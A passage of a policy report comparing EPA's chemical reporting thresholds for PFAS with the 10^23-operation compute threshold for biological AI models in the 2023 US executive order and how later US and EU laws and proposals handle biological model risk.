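Facilities' reports for 2024, the first year under the new rule, were due on July 1, 2025. EPA (2025) published preliminary data on August 5 without a count of PFAS forms or an analysis of trends, so the release does not show how much the rule increased reporting. If EPA's forecast was right, the number of forms rose from 168 for 2023 to between 791 and 2,183 for 2024. If facilities again filed only about a third of the additional forms EPA forecast, as they did for the PBT chemicals other than dioxins in 2000, the total would be between about 370 and 810.

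EPA's *2024 TRI Preliminary Dataset* includes data from individual forms, so researchers can make the count themselves. But subtracting the 2023 total from the 2024 total would overstate the effect of the rule, because reporting was already rising by about 40 forms a year between 2021 and 2023. On that trend, facilities would have filed roughly 210 forms for 2024 under the old rules.

Seven PFAS also joined the list for 2024, so a fair comparison should leave them out. New listings seem to have added little to the totals in earlier years. According to EPA's *PFAS* profile for 2023, the amount of PFAS that facilities managed as waste rose by 740,000 pounds between 2020 and 2023. The 17 PFAS added during that time made up about 109,000 pounds, or 7%, of the 2023 total of 1.56 million pounds.

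| Source of the increase in PFAS waste, 2020 to 2023 | Pounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 17 newly listed PFAS | About 109,000 | 15% |
| PFAS on the list since 2020 | About 631,000 | 85% |

The exemptions did not change in those years, so they cannot explain the 85% either. Facilities may have become better at finding PFAS in their records, or waste companies may have received more of them, but the reason is unclear from the totals.

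The effect of the exemptions should be clearest among facilities that process or use PFAS already listed in 2023. If forms from those facilities multiplied while forms from manufacturers and waste companies rose slowly, that would be good evidence that the exemptions had kept processors and users from reporting. It would not show whether ending the de minimis exemption or improving suppliers' notices had the larger effect, because both changes began in the same year. Removing Form A should not affect the total number of forms, since a facility that used it must now file Form R instead.

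The total pounds reported would be a poor measure of the rule's success. Hazardous-waste companies reported 82% of all PFAS releases for 2023, so hundreds of new reports from factories that use coatings might hardly change the national total. Those reports would still give people who live nearby new information.

### New listings and the threshold review

Nine more PFAS were added to the list for 2025, bringing the total to 205. One of them had met the criteria earlier, but EPA could not list it until its identity stopped being confidential in May 2024. On February 23, 2026, EPA completed the rule adding sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate, with first reports due by July 1, 2027. *EPA adds 'forever chemical' to reporting requirements* (Borst, 2026) counts it as the 206th PFAS on the list.

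In October 2024, EPA proposed a larger change. It would list 16 more PFAS individually and 15 categories that cover over 100 others, all as chemicals of special concern, and would move some PFAS already on the list into the categories. EPA also asked for comments on what threshold to set for the new listings. The change was still a proposal in late February 2026, according to EPA's *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI*.

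The present threshold applies to each PFAS separately, so a factory that uses 90 pounds each of five related PFAS, or 450 pounds in total, does not have to report any of them. If all five belonged to one category with a 100-pound threshold, the factory would have to add them together and report. Grouping chemicals can therefore extend reporting as much as lowering the threshold would.

EPA also had to finish its first review of the 100-pound threshold by December 2024. It kept the threshold because it did not yet have enough data to justify a change. EPA expects to review the threshold again once it has five years of reports without the exemptions. Those reports would cover 2024 to 2028, with the last forms due in July 2029.

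EPA added that if few facilities continue to report, it may need to lower the threshold to capture a "substantial majority" of releases, which the 1986 Act requires a revised threshold to do. But a low count could also mean that few facilities in the listed industries release much of these PFAS. To tell the difference, EPA would need an estimate of total releases that doesn't rely on the TRI. In 1999, it said it could not reliably make that kind of estimate for PBT chemicals.

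## Biological sequence models: 10^23 operations

One clause of Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, set the threshold for biological AI models at 10^23 operations. This figure was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own, which it never did. Like Congress with its 100-pound threshold for PFAS, the White House never explained its choice.

### What section 4.2 required

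*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws, reproduces the order's text. Section 4.2(b) applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

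Developers had to give the federal government, through the Commerce Department, three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights (the finished parameters), and how they kept the weights safe
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws.

Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, developers had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use. As in the TRI, the duty at that stage covered information the developer already had, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

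The order's wording left some doubt about which biological models it covered. Section 4.2(a) put the duty on companies developing potential "dual-use foundation models". The order defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data, works in a wide range of contexts, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or health, or could easily become so. Training a protein model with 3 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than the biological threshold. But such a model has too few parameters to meet the definition and is trained on one narrow kind of data.

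The words "any model" in section 4.2(b) suggest that the White House wanted such a model included anyway. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* interprets the order the same way.

Also, only "companies" had to report on models, whereas companies, individuals and other organizations all had to report large computing clusters. Universities and non-profit institutes build many biological models, and they could have argued that they were not companies.

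The order mostly did not cover foreign developers. It required the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models, but the interim threshold for those reports was 10^26 operations, with no lower threshold for biological data.

### The case for a lower number

Biological sequence models learn patterns in proteins, DNA or RNA much as language models learn patterns in text. Some predict a protein's shape, and others propose new proteins with a chosen function. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown, warned soon after the order came out that people could misuse such design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to get dangerous sequences past the checks at companies that make custom DNA.

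These models are also much smaller than leading language models, partly because there is less to learn from. Epoch AI estimated that public databases hold about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids each, that is about 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that read all of them once would use

6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 operations,

which is less than 1% of the general threshold. To reach 10^26 in one pass through the same data, a model would need about 12 trillion parameters. Developers can repeat data, and the databases keep growing, but a protein model could clearly be the best in the world and still be nowhere near 10^26.

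This is a good argument for a separate threshold, but it does not show that the threshold should be 10^23. The White House did not explain the number in its order, and neither did the Commerce Department in its later proposal (Federal Register, 2024). CSET pointed out that the lower number meant more oversight for biological models but did not say where the number came from.

Heim wrote in April 2024 that the biological frontier "might only sit at" 10^23 operations, which is the most useful clue to why the drafters chose that threshold. They may have picked the round number nearest to the compute used for the largest biological models of the day. If so, they treated biological models differently from other models. One biological model had already passed 10^23, while no publicly known model had reached the 10^26 threshold for other models. Heim took the 10^26 threshold to reflect a judgment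 that no existing model was a significant concern.

The comparison with the TRI is an analytical one, and there is no sign that chemical reporting played a part in the order's history. The order and the proposal do not mention it in connection with the thresholds. Heim lists several everyday thresholds for comparison, including the weight of cars and drones, the height of buildings and the distance boats must keep from whales, but no chemical ones.

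### From xTrimoPGLM-100B to Evo 2

The model that had passed 10^23 was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations,

or six times the threshold.

The hardware gives a rough check on the formula's answer. Epoch AI reports that the developers used 768 NVIDIA A100 chips for 163 days, from January 18 to June 30, 2023. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second at its peak, so the chips could have performed at most about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time. The formula's answer is 18% of that maximum, which is low but plausible for a long training run with interruptions. The true total may be higher, because the developers wrote in July that training was continuing.

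If training ran at a steady rate, the model would have passed 10^23 operations in mid-February 2023, eight months before the order. It was the first known candidate for a biological report under the order, but its developers did not have to file one because they were in China.

Two large American models followed. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, announced the protein model ESM3 in June 2024 and put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 operations. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, and its partners announced Evo 2 in February 2025. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

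| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute | Multiple of 10^23 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Tsinghua University and BioMap | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 | 0.6% |
| ESM3 (2024) | EvolutionaryScale | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 | 1.1% |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Arc Institute and partners | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 | 2.2% |

All three are far above the biological threshold and far below the general one. At the price and efficiency assumed earlier for the H100 chip, the computing for Evo 2 would cost about $2.8 million, which a well-funded institute could afford.

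The compute figures for protein and DNA models are not quite comparable. Three letters of DNA encode one amino acid, so a model that reads DNA one letter at a time needs three tokens where a protein model needs one. With the same number of parameters, it uses three times the compute to read the same stretch of gene. The extra compute is not wasted, because DNA also contains information that proteins do not, such as the sequences that switch genes on and off. But a single threshold for both kinds of model does not account for the difference in what a token represents.

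### How quickly the threshold would age

At least three models had passed 10^23 operations by early 2025, and others probably have since. Epoch AI's data end in early 2024, when only xTrimoPGLM-100B was over the threshold but more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of it.

Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological sequence models grew by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over six years. The estimate depends on how many small models are left out, because the dataset mixes tiny academic projects with large ones. Dropping the smallest 20%, 30% or 40% in each year gave annual growth factors between 8.7 and 10.4. A laboratory that trained a model with 10^22 operations in early 2024 and scaled up at that rate would have crossed the 10^23 threshold about a year later.

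Training compute for the largest models has grown more slowly than Epoch AI's trend of 8 to 10 times a year. At that rate, starting from xTrimoPGLM-100B in mid-2023, the record in February 2025 would have been around 2 × 10^25 operations. Evo 2 used about a tenth of that, which is growth of just over 2 times a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Epoch AI, because its trend covers many models and xTrimoPGLM-100B was well ahead of the others. Even so, extending the earlier trend to the present would be unwise.

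The order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date, but it is not obvious whether an update should raise or lower them. Better training methods get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. Heim points out that society may also become better at coping with a given capability, or may learn that it was less dangerous than people feared, and either would be a reason to leave the threshold alone or raise it. In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Encode Justice, a youth movement for AI safety, asked the Commerce Department to revise its thresholds twice a year. For comparison, EPA has kept its reporting threshold for lead at 100 pounds since 2001.

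### What "primarily" means for mixed data

The order did not define "primarily". The natural reading is more than half. Developers could then have escaped the lower threshold by adding text.

Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022, is a real example of a mixed model. It has 120 billion parameters and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its training data included protein and gene databases but were mostly scientific text, so Epoch AI concluded that the model was probably exempt.

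Epoch AI also described a more extreme case, in which a developer trains a language model with 10^25 operations and includes every known protein sequence in the data. A model of that size is typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the 1.4 trillion tokens of protein data would still make up only 14% of the total. About 1.4 × 10^24 operations would go into learning from proteins, more than twice what xTrimoPGLM-100B used, but the developer would not have to report.

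Encode Justice made a similar point with smaller numbers. If one model's training data are 60% biological and another's are 40%, but the second has twice as much data, the second was trained on more biological data but falls outside the rule. The table shows this case, assuming both models have 30 billion parameters, alongside Epoch AI's language model.

| | 60% biological | 40% biological | Large language model |
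|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Biological tokens | 0.6 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Total operations | 1.8 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 10^25 |
| Operations on biological data | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| If "primarily" means more than half | Reports | Does not report | Does not report |
| If only operations on biological data count | Reports | Reports | Reports |

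The last row follows a proposal by Heim to count only the computing power used on biological data. This would remove the incentive to pad the data with text. It would also require developers of language models to know how much biological data they had collected, which may be hard if the data come from a general sweep of the internet. EPA faced the same difficulty with trace chemicals and resolved it by asking facilities to count only what they knew about.

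Encode Justice suggested either a fixed percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data, and acknowledged that both have faults. A percentage would make the rule clearer but exclude the 40% model, unless the percentage was quite low. A quantity would cover that model but wouldn't account for its size or how well it learns.

Padding a purely biological model's training data until it was half text would roughly double the compute if the model stayed the same size. Near the threshold, on the earlier assumptions, this would cost another $125,000. A laboratory with a tight budget would probably rather file the report. A company already training a large mixed model for commercial reasons would escape the lower threshold without any padding.

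### Compute and biological capability

A compute threshold makes sense only if more compute tends to produce a more capable model. The evidence for this is strong for language models but mixed for biological models.

Epoch AI wrote that protein language models had benefited greatly from scale. In its main example, xTrimoPGLM-100B did better than Meta's 15-billion-parameter ESM2 on most benchmark tasks and showed promise in generating new proteins with plausible shapes. But the two models differ in design as well as size, so compute may not explain all of the improvement.

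ProteinGym, however, a public set of tests, measures how well models predict the effects of mutations, and the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM2 does no better on it than a version with 650 million parameters. These two models share a design, so the comparison is cleaner, but it covers only one kind of task. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, used well under a tenth of the threshold amount of compute.

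Heim explains that the relationship between compute and capability has a different slope and starting point in each domain. He thought 10^23 might suit models that predict what proteins do, while models for some other tasks might need a lower threshold. That would mean several biological thresholds, each with its own definition open to dispute.

The content of the training data matters at least as much. In UniProtKB, a large protein database, about 97% of sequences come from cellular organisms such as plants, animals and bacteria, and 2% come from viruses, only some of which cause disease. The threshold counts an operation on yeast data the same as one on data from a dangerous virus. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants as a precaution, so the model performs much worse on them than its 2.2 × 10^24 operations would suggest. Conversely,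 a small model trained only on pathogens could fall far below the threshold.

In March 2025, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded, in a study commissioned by the order, that existing biological AI tools could help design individual molecules but not a new virus. In September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had made working viruses with genomes designed by AI. These viruses infect only bacteria and resemble a well-known natural one, so they fall some way short of what the National Academies meant by a new virus, but they suggest that the study's conclusion may not hold for long.

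The researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo. Evo has 7 billion parameters, and training it on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations. That is about an eighth of the threshold, so a rule meant to give early notice of such abilities would not have covered it.

Encode Justice supported a separate biological threshold but acknowledged this weakness. It wrote that narrow models "well below the proposed thresholds" could be as risky as a general model above them, and cited a 2022 experiment in which an AI system proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons in hours. That system worked with small molecules rather than biological sequences, so the lower threshold would not have applied to it, however much compute it used.

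### Language models as the other source of risk

CSET divided the AI tools that might increase biological risk into design tools and chatbots, which tend to help different people. Using a design tool takes some expertise, and somebody still has to make and test the resulting sequence in a laboratory. A chatbot can explain things to a beginner, and it could help someone gather information and plan an attack.

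The first example in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is a model that substantially lowers "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Concern about non-experts has since become more prominent. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic released its general-purpose model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July.

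These precautions do not prove that either model would help in practice, but developers took them with their own products, which learn mainly from text. On this evidence, someone concerned mostly about amateurs has more reason to worry about language models, which the 10^23 threshold does not cover. The design tools deserve more attention if the concern is skilled groups trying to make a pathogen worse than natural ones.

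The division is also becoming less clear. A language model that can operate a design tool for its user reduces the expertise the tool requires. Neither threshold covers such combinations, because each applies to one model at a time.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds answer most of these objections by saying that the threshold is only a first filter, which picks out models for a closer look. On this view, it hardly matters that many models above 10^23 operations are harmless, because their developers would only have to file a report.

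The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold but not for dangerous ones below it, because the filter doesn't select those for a closer look. This is a smaller problem with language models, since the most capable ones are usually trained with the most compute. The evidence on Evo and ProteinGym suggests that compute tracks capability less closely in biological models.

Heim supports compute thresholds in general but had reservations about this one, partly because of the burden of reporting. At 10^26 operations, only a handful of rich companies have to report, but a low enough threshold could cover an amount of compute that many laboratories use regularly. A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. A cloud company would notice a customer who used enough chips for 10^26 operations, but a hundred chips running for a month is an ordinary order, and a university may own that many.

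He also doubted that the closer look would go well. Testing a biological model is quite different from testing a chatbot and has its own dangers. A red team that made a model's most worrying designs in a laboratory to see whether they worked might create the thing it was trying to prevent. Even a written account of the results would have to be kept strictly secret.

Heim expected most of the benefit to come from traditional measures against biological risk, such as monitoring wastewater for pathogens and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The executive order made federal research funding depend on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. This requirement applies when a design is made into a physical object, whichever model produced the design, but CSET noted that it would not stop someone who works without federal money.

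One argument for reporting is stronger for biological models than for language models. According to Epoch AI, most developers of biological models let anyone download their code and weights. This makes the order's question about how a developer protects its weights rather pointless. But nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, so notice of planned training is worth more than it would be for a model that stays on a company's servers.

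Safeguards are also weaker in a model that people can download. The defence think tank CNAS (2023) published an annotated copy of the order, in which Paul Scharre explained that a user can often train away a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars. He was writing about general models, but the same applies to any model with public weights. The useful time for a government to ask questions about a model like Evo 2 is before its release, and a report due while training is still being planned would allow that.

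### The 2024 proposal and the revocation

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed replacing the one-off survey with a permanent rule. Anyone in the United States who planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within six months would have to notify the bureau each quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. After the last such activity, a developer would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

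The proposal resolved some of the order's ambiguities. It defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which matches the usual formula. It also counted fine-tuning as training, against Heim's advice.

The bureau mentioned the biological threshold only in its request for comments, not in the text of the rule. It wrote that biological models over 10^23 operations "will be addressed in a separate survey." So the department kept the lower threshold in principle but postponed its use. It gave no reason for surveying these models separately.

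One likely reason is that the bureau's analysis of costs would not have held for biological models. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, so it could certify that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses or other small organizations. That would have been much harder to certify with a threshold that costs about $125,000 to reach. The bureau expected all new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the rule. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of full-time work for one person, which a large AI company would hardly notice but a university laboratory might.

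On October 4, three weeks after the proposal, the government published NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). In it, the US AI Safety Institute asked for public comments on how to develop and use such models safely. The request also covered chemical models, which the order's lower threshold had left out.

No report on a biological model is publicly known. According to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note to clients from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the department had already received responses from major AI developers and computing providers. The note mentions no biological developer. ESM3 was the clearest case for a report, because an American company, EvolutionaryScale, trained the 98-billion-parameter model with eleven times the threshold compute while the order was in force. The lack of a public record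 does not show that none was filed. The department had to keep responses confidential, so EvolutionaryScale could have filed one without the public hearing about it.

The comment period ended on October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from mid-November, still lists the rule as a proposal. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The department had not finished the rule by then, and there was no public sign of the separate biological survey. The 10^23 threshold therefore no longer applied when the Arc Institute announced Evo 2 a month later.

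## Biological triggers in later laws, bills and proposals

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, both in force in October 2026, do not set a separate, lower compute threshold for biological models. The New York and Illinois laws, which are much like California's and take effect on January 1, 2027, do not set one either. All four laws treat biological weapons as a risk of advanced AI, but none covers a developer solely because it trained a model on biological data.

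| Law | In force | Compute threshold | Lower threshold for biological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | None |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10^26 operations | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | 10^26 operations | None |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | None, but officials may consider whether a model works with biological sequences |

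### Three state laws with one threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Evo 2, the Arc Institute's large DNA model, falls below that threshold by a factor of about 45. Lowering the threshold would not be enough to cover it, because the law has two other requirements. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The developer of a protein model could argue that the model meets none of these three criteria.

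The other filter is revenue: only developers with more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. A smaller developer above the compute threshold, such as a research institute, must report serious incidents and publish a short notice for each model. The notice covers items such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and does not have to mention biological risk.

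The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This affects what developers of the largest models must assess, but it does not extend the law to any other models.

The legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also conceded that these companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The passage does not mention biological models, but it applies well to them.

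California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria would be useful for any trigger, but the review is unlikely to produce a biological threshold because it is meant to keep the definition focused on models at the frontier of AI in general, and only the legislature can change the law.

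New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State when they do academic research on AI models.

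That exemption has little effect today because 10^26 operations cost about $125 million at the price assumed earlier. It would matter if New York added a threshold of 10^23. A university in Manhattan could then train a protein model without reporting it, while a non-profit institute in California that offered the same model to New Yorkers would have to report it.

Illinois followed with an act signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act has the same threshold. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest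 in the company. Such audits would be a strong way to verify reports on biological models, but the act does not cover those models.

Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating AI, so none of them can set its own biological threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common state model is emerging from the three laws. If other states copy that model, they will probably copy the single threshold too.

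### The European figure of 10^23 operations

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" AI models in two tiers. Developers of all such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model also poses "systemic risk", its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

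The Act does not give a number for the first tier, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) does. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

This is the same figure as the biological threshold in the 2023 US order, but it has a different origin. The Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters are general enough to count. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is roughly what developers use to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, this means about

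10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) = 17 trillion tokens.

That is a plausible amount of text, but far more protein data than public databases contain. A protein model with a billion parameters, trained once on all 1.4 trillion available tokens, would use 8.4 × 10^21 operations, about a twelfth of the threshold. The Commission's conversion from size to compute therefore works for language models but not for protein models, regardless of what the model can generate.

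The requirement to generate language, images or video excludes most biological models. The Commission reasoned that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other output gives such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the rules include a chess model and a model of weather or physical systems, each trained with 10^24 operations.

Adding text to a biological model's training data could have exempted the model from the 2023 order's lower threshold. But in Europe, a large protein model that also learned to write fluent text would be more likely to come under the rules, while a model trained only on biological sequences stays out.

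The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that misses the criterion can still count as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks well. The Commission could apply this exception to biological models, but their developers cannot know in advance whether it will.

### Whether protein sequences are a language

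Melissa Hopkins, a health security policy adviser at Johns Hopkins University, wants the Commission to bring the largest biological models under the rules. In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) proposes two ways to do this without amending the Act.

One option is to treat protein and DNA sequences as language. ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein model, processes and generates strings of amino acids much as a chatbot does with words, and the guidelines don't say that the language must be human. The other option is to use the exception for unusually general models. ESM3 works with a protein's sequence, three-dimensional shape and function, and other biological software can use its output.

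In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue for the same outcome but do not think the current guidelines allow the first route. They point out that the Commission mentions speech and describes language as a means of communication, which suggests that it means human language. This is the better reading, because a chess model can also write its moves as strings of symbols, and the Commission plainly did not mean to include chess models.

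The second route is more promising, since the Act never defines "significant generality". A model that can design, complete and compare many kinds of protein performs distinct tasks, although all of them concern proteins. Hopkins argues that even a narrow biological model might qualify because people can combine it with others, but this goes too far, since it would make almost any scientific software general-purpose.

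The EU Artificial Intelligence Act mentions the danger that AI will lower barriers to weapons development, and one of its annexes gives "biological sequences" as an example of inputs and outputs that officials may consider when they decide whether a model poses systemic risk. But officials can put a model in the Act's stricter tier only if it is general-purpose, so a model that works only with biological sequences may never be assessed under that annex.

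The choice of ESM3 as a test case also reveals a problem that a new definition of language would not solve. EvolutionaryScale made the model in three sizes. Anyone can download the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, while the larger ones are available only through the company's filtered online service. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version, but that is the figure for the largest, with 98 billion parameters. On the 771 billion training tokens they cite, the small version would have needed only about

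6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 = 6.5 × 10^21 operations.

| | ESM3, smallest | ESM3, largest | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 6.5 × 10^21 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Public can download the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generates human language | No | No | No |
| Meets the Commission's criterion | No | No | No |
| Would meet it if sequences counted as language | No | Yes | Yes |
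| Passes 10^25 operations | No | No | No |

If the Commission accepted Hopkins's first argument, the rules would cover the version of ESM3 that already has access controls but miss the downloadable version, which has none and is the one Qureshi and colleagues were worried about. Recital 98 of the Act would support their case better than the compute figure does, since it suggests a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

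The new status would also achieve little by itself. All three models are below 10^25 operations, so they would enter only the lighter tier unless the Commission designated them individually. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of free and open-source models in that tier can avoid most of the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Neither would reduce the risk of a biological weapon, though officials might learn from the summary whether the data included dangerous viruses.

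Qureshi and colleagues therefore propose that the Commission designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk and rewrite the guidelines to recognize generality within one field, both of which it could do alone. They also suggest amending the Act so that officials could designate a biological model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be the cleanest solution because it would remove the argument about language, but it would require a long legislative process. Finally, they suggest adding biological models to EU export controls, though these controls would not stop misuse by someone already inside the EU.

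### Federal policy after the order

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses biological risk through research funding and government testing. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* lists the plan's biosecurity provisions and adds recommendations. These provisions and recommendations cover three alternatives to a compute threshold: checks on orders for synthetic DNA, tests of what a model can do, and controls on sensitive data. Researchers have also tried a fourth, rating individual tools by how much they might help an attacker.

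| Alternative | Who would face checks | What an official could examine |
|---|---|---|
| DNA order screening | DNA suppliers, equipment makers and their customers | Order records and screening procedures |
| Capability tests | Developers of a few selected models | The model's results on set tests |
| Data access controls | Researchers who request sensitive data | Identity checks and access records |
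| Tool ratings | Developers of highly rated tools | The evidence behind each rating |

Congress could also attach conditions to the use of government-funded computers, and Hopkins suggests requiring controls on dangerous data. She discusses the CREATE AI Act of 2025, a bill still before Congress when she wrote, which would authorize and fund a national pool of computing, data and models for researchers. The bill is not a reporting law, but such a pool would give that requirement more force.

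### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The Action Plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer. The 2023 order had a similar condition, and Executive Order 14292 renewed it in 2025. Like the 2025 order, the plan calls for enforcement instead of relying on voluntary declarations of compliance.

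This is the easiest of the four alternatives to verify. An inspector can check a supplier's records or place a test order without knowing which AI model, if any, produced the sequence. The work falls mainly on suppliers, so most academic laboratories that build models would have no new report to write.

The main weakness is that the condition does not apply to buyers without federal money, as CSET noted about the original order. A customer can also split a purchase among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. The plan calls for suppliers to share data to detect this. Hopkins suggests that an independent body run the database so that suppliers can't see their competitors' orders, and she thinks Congress would probably have to pay for it.

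Screening also works best on sequences that resemble known threats. If an AI model designs something dangerous but unfamiliar, the supplier may have nothing to compare it with. Screening can therefore make a biological threshold less necessary for familiar pathogens, but it protects less against the new designs that prompted the lower threshold.

### Tests of specified capabilities

The Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate leading AI systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers. Hopkins wants these evaluations to include some biological models. She argues that a language model mostly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while a biological model could also make the worst attack more harmful.

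She estimates that very few biological models deserve such tests now. CAISI would choose models by their training data, generality, size and compute, and by how well they work with other models, then offer tests under voluntary agreements. She also wants CAISI to focus on abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because running dozens of costly tests for every conceivable harm would spend money on smaller risks.

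Unlike compute, a capability test measures what regulators care about. But officials must still decide which models to test, and compute is one of the factors on Hopkins's list. California asks whether developers can know in advance whether a trigger will apply, and with this one they can't, because they learn the test result only after training the model. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer who expects a bad result can decline the test.

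The European Commission is considering a similar move. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy and may in future use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Using benchmarks for biological models would first require designing ones that do not themselves produce dangerous information, a concern Heim raised about red-team testing.

### Controls on sensitive data

Another approach is to restrict the data that would make a model dangerous. Hopkins suggests that CAISI identify biological datasets that could enable a pandemic, such as new data on how easily pathogens spread or evade immunity. Scientists would have to follow access rules for those datasets to receive federal funding or use government computing.

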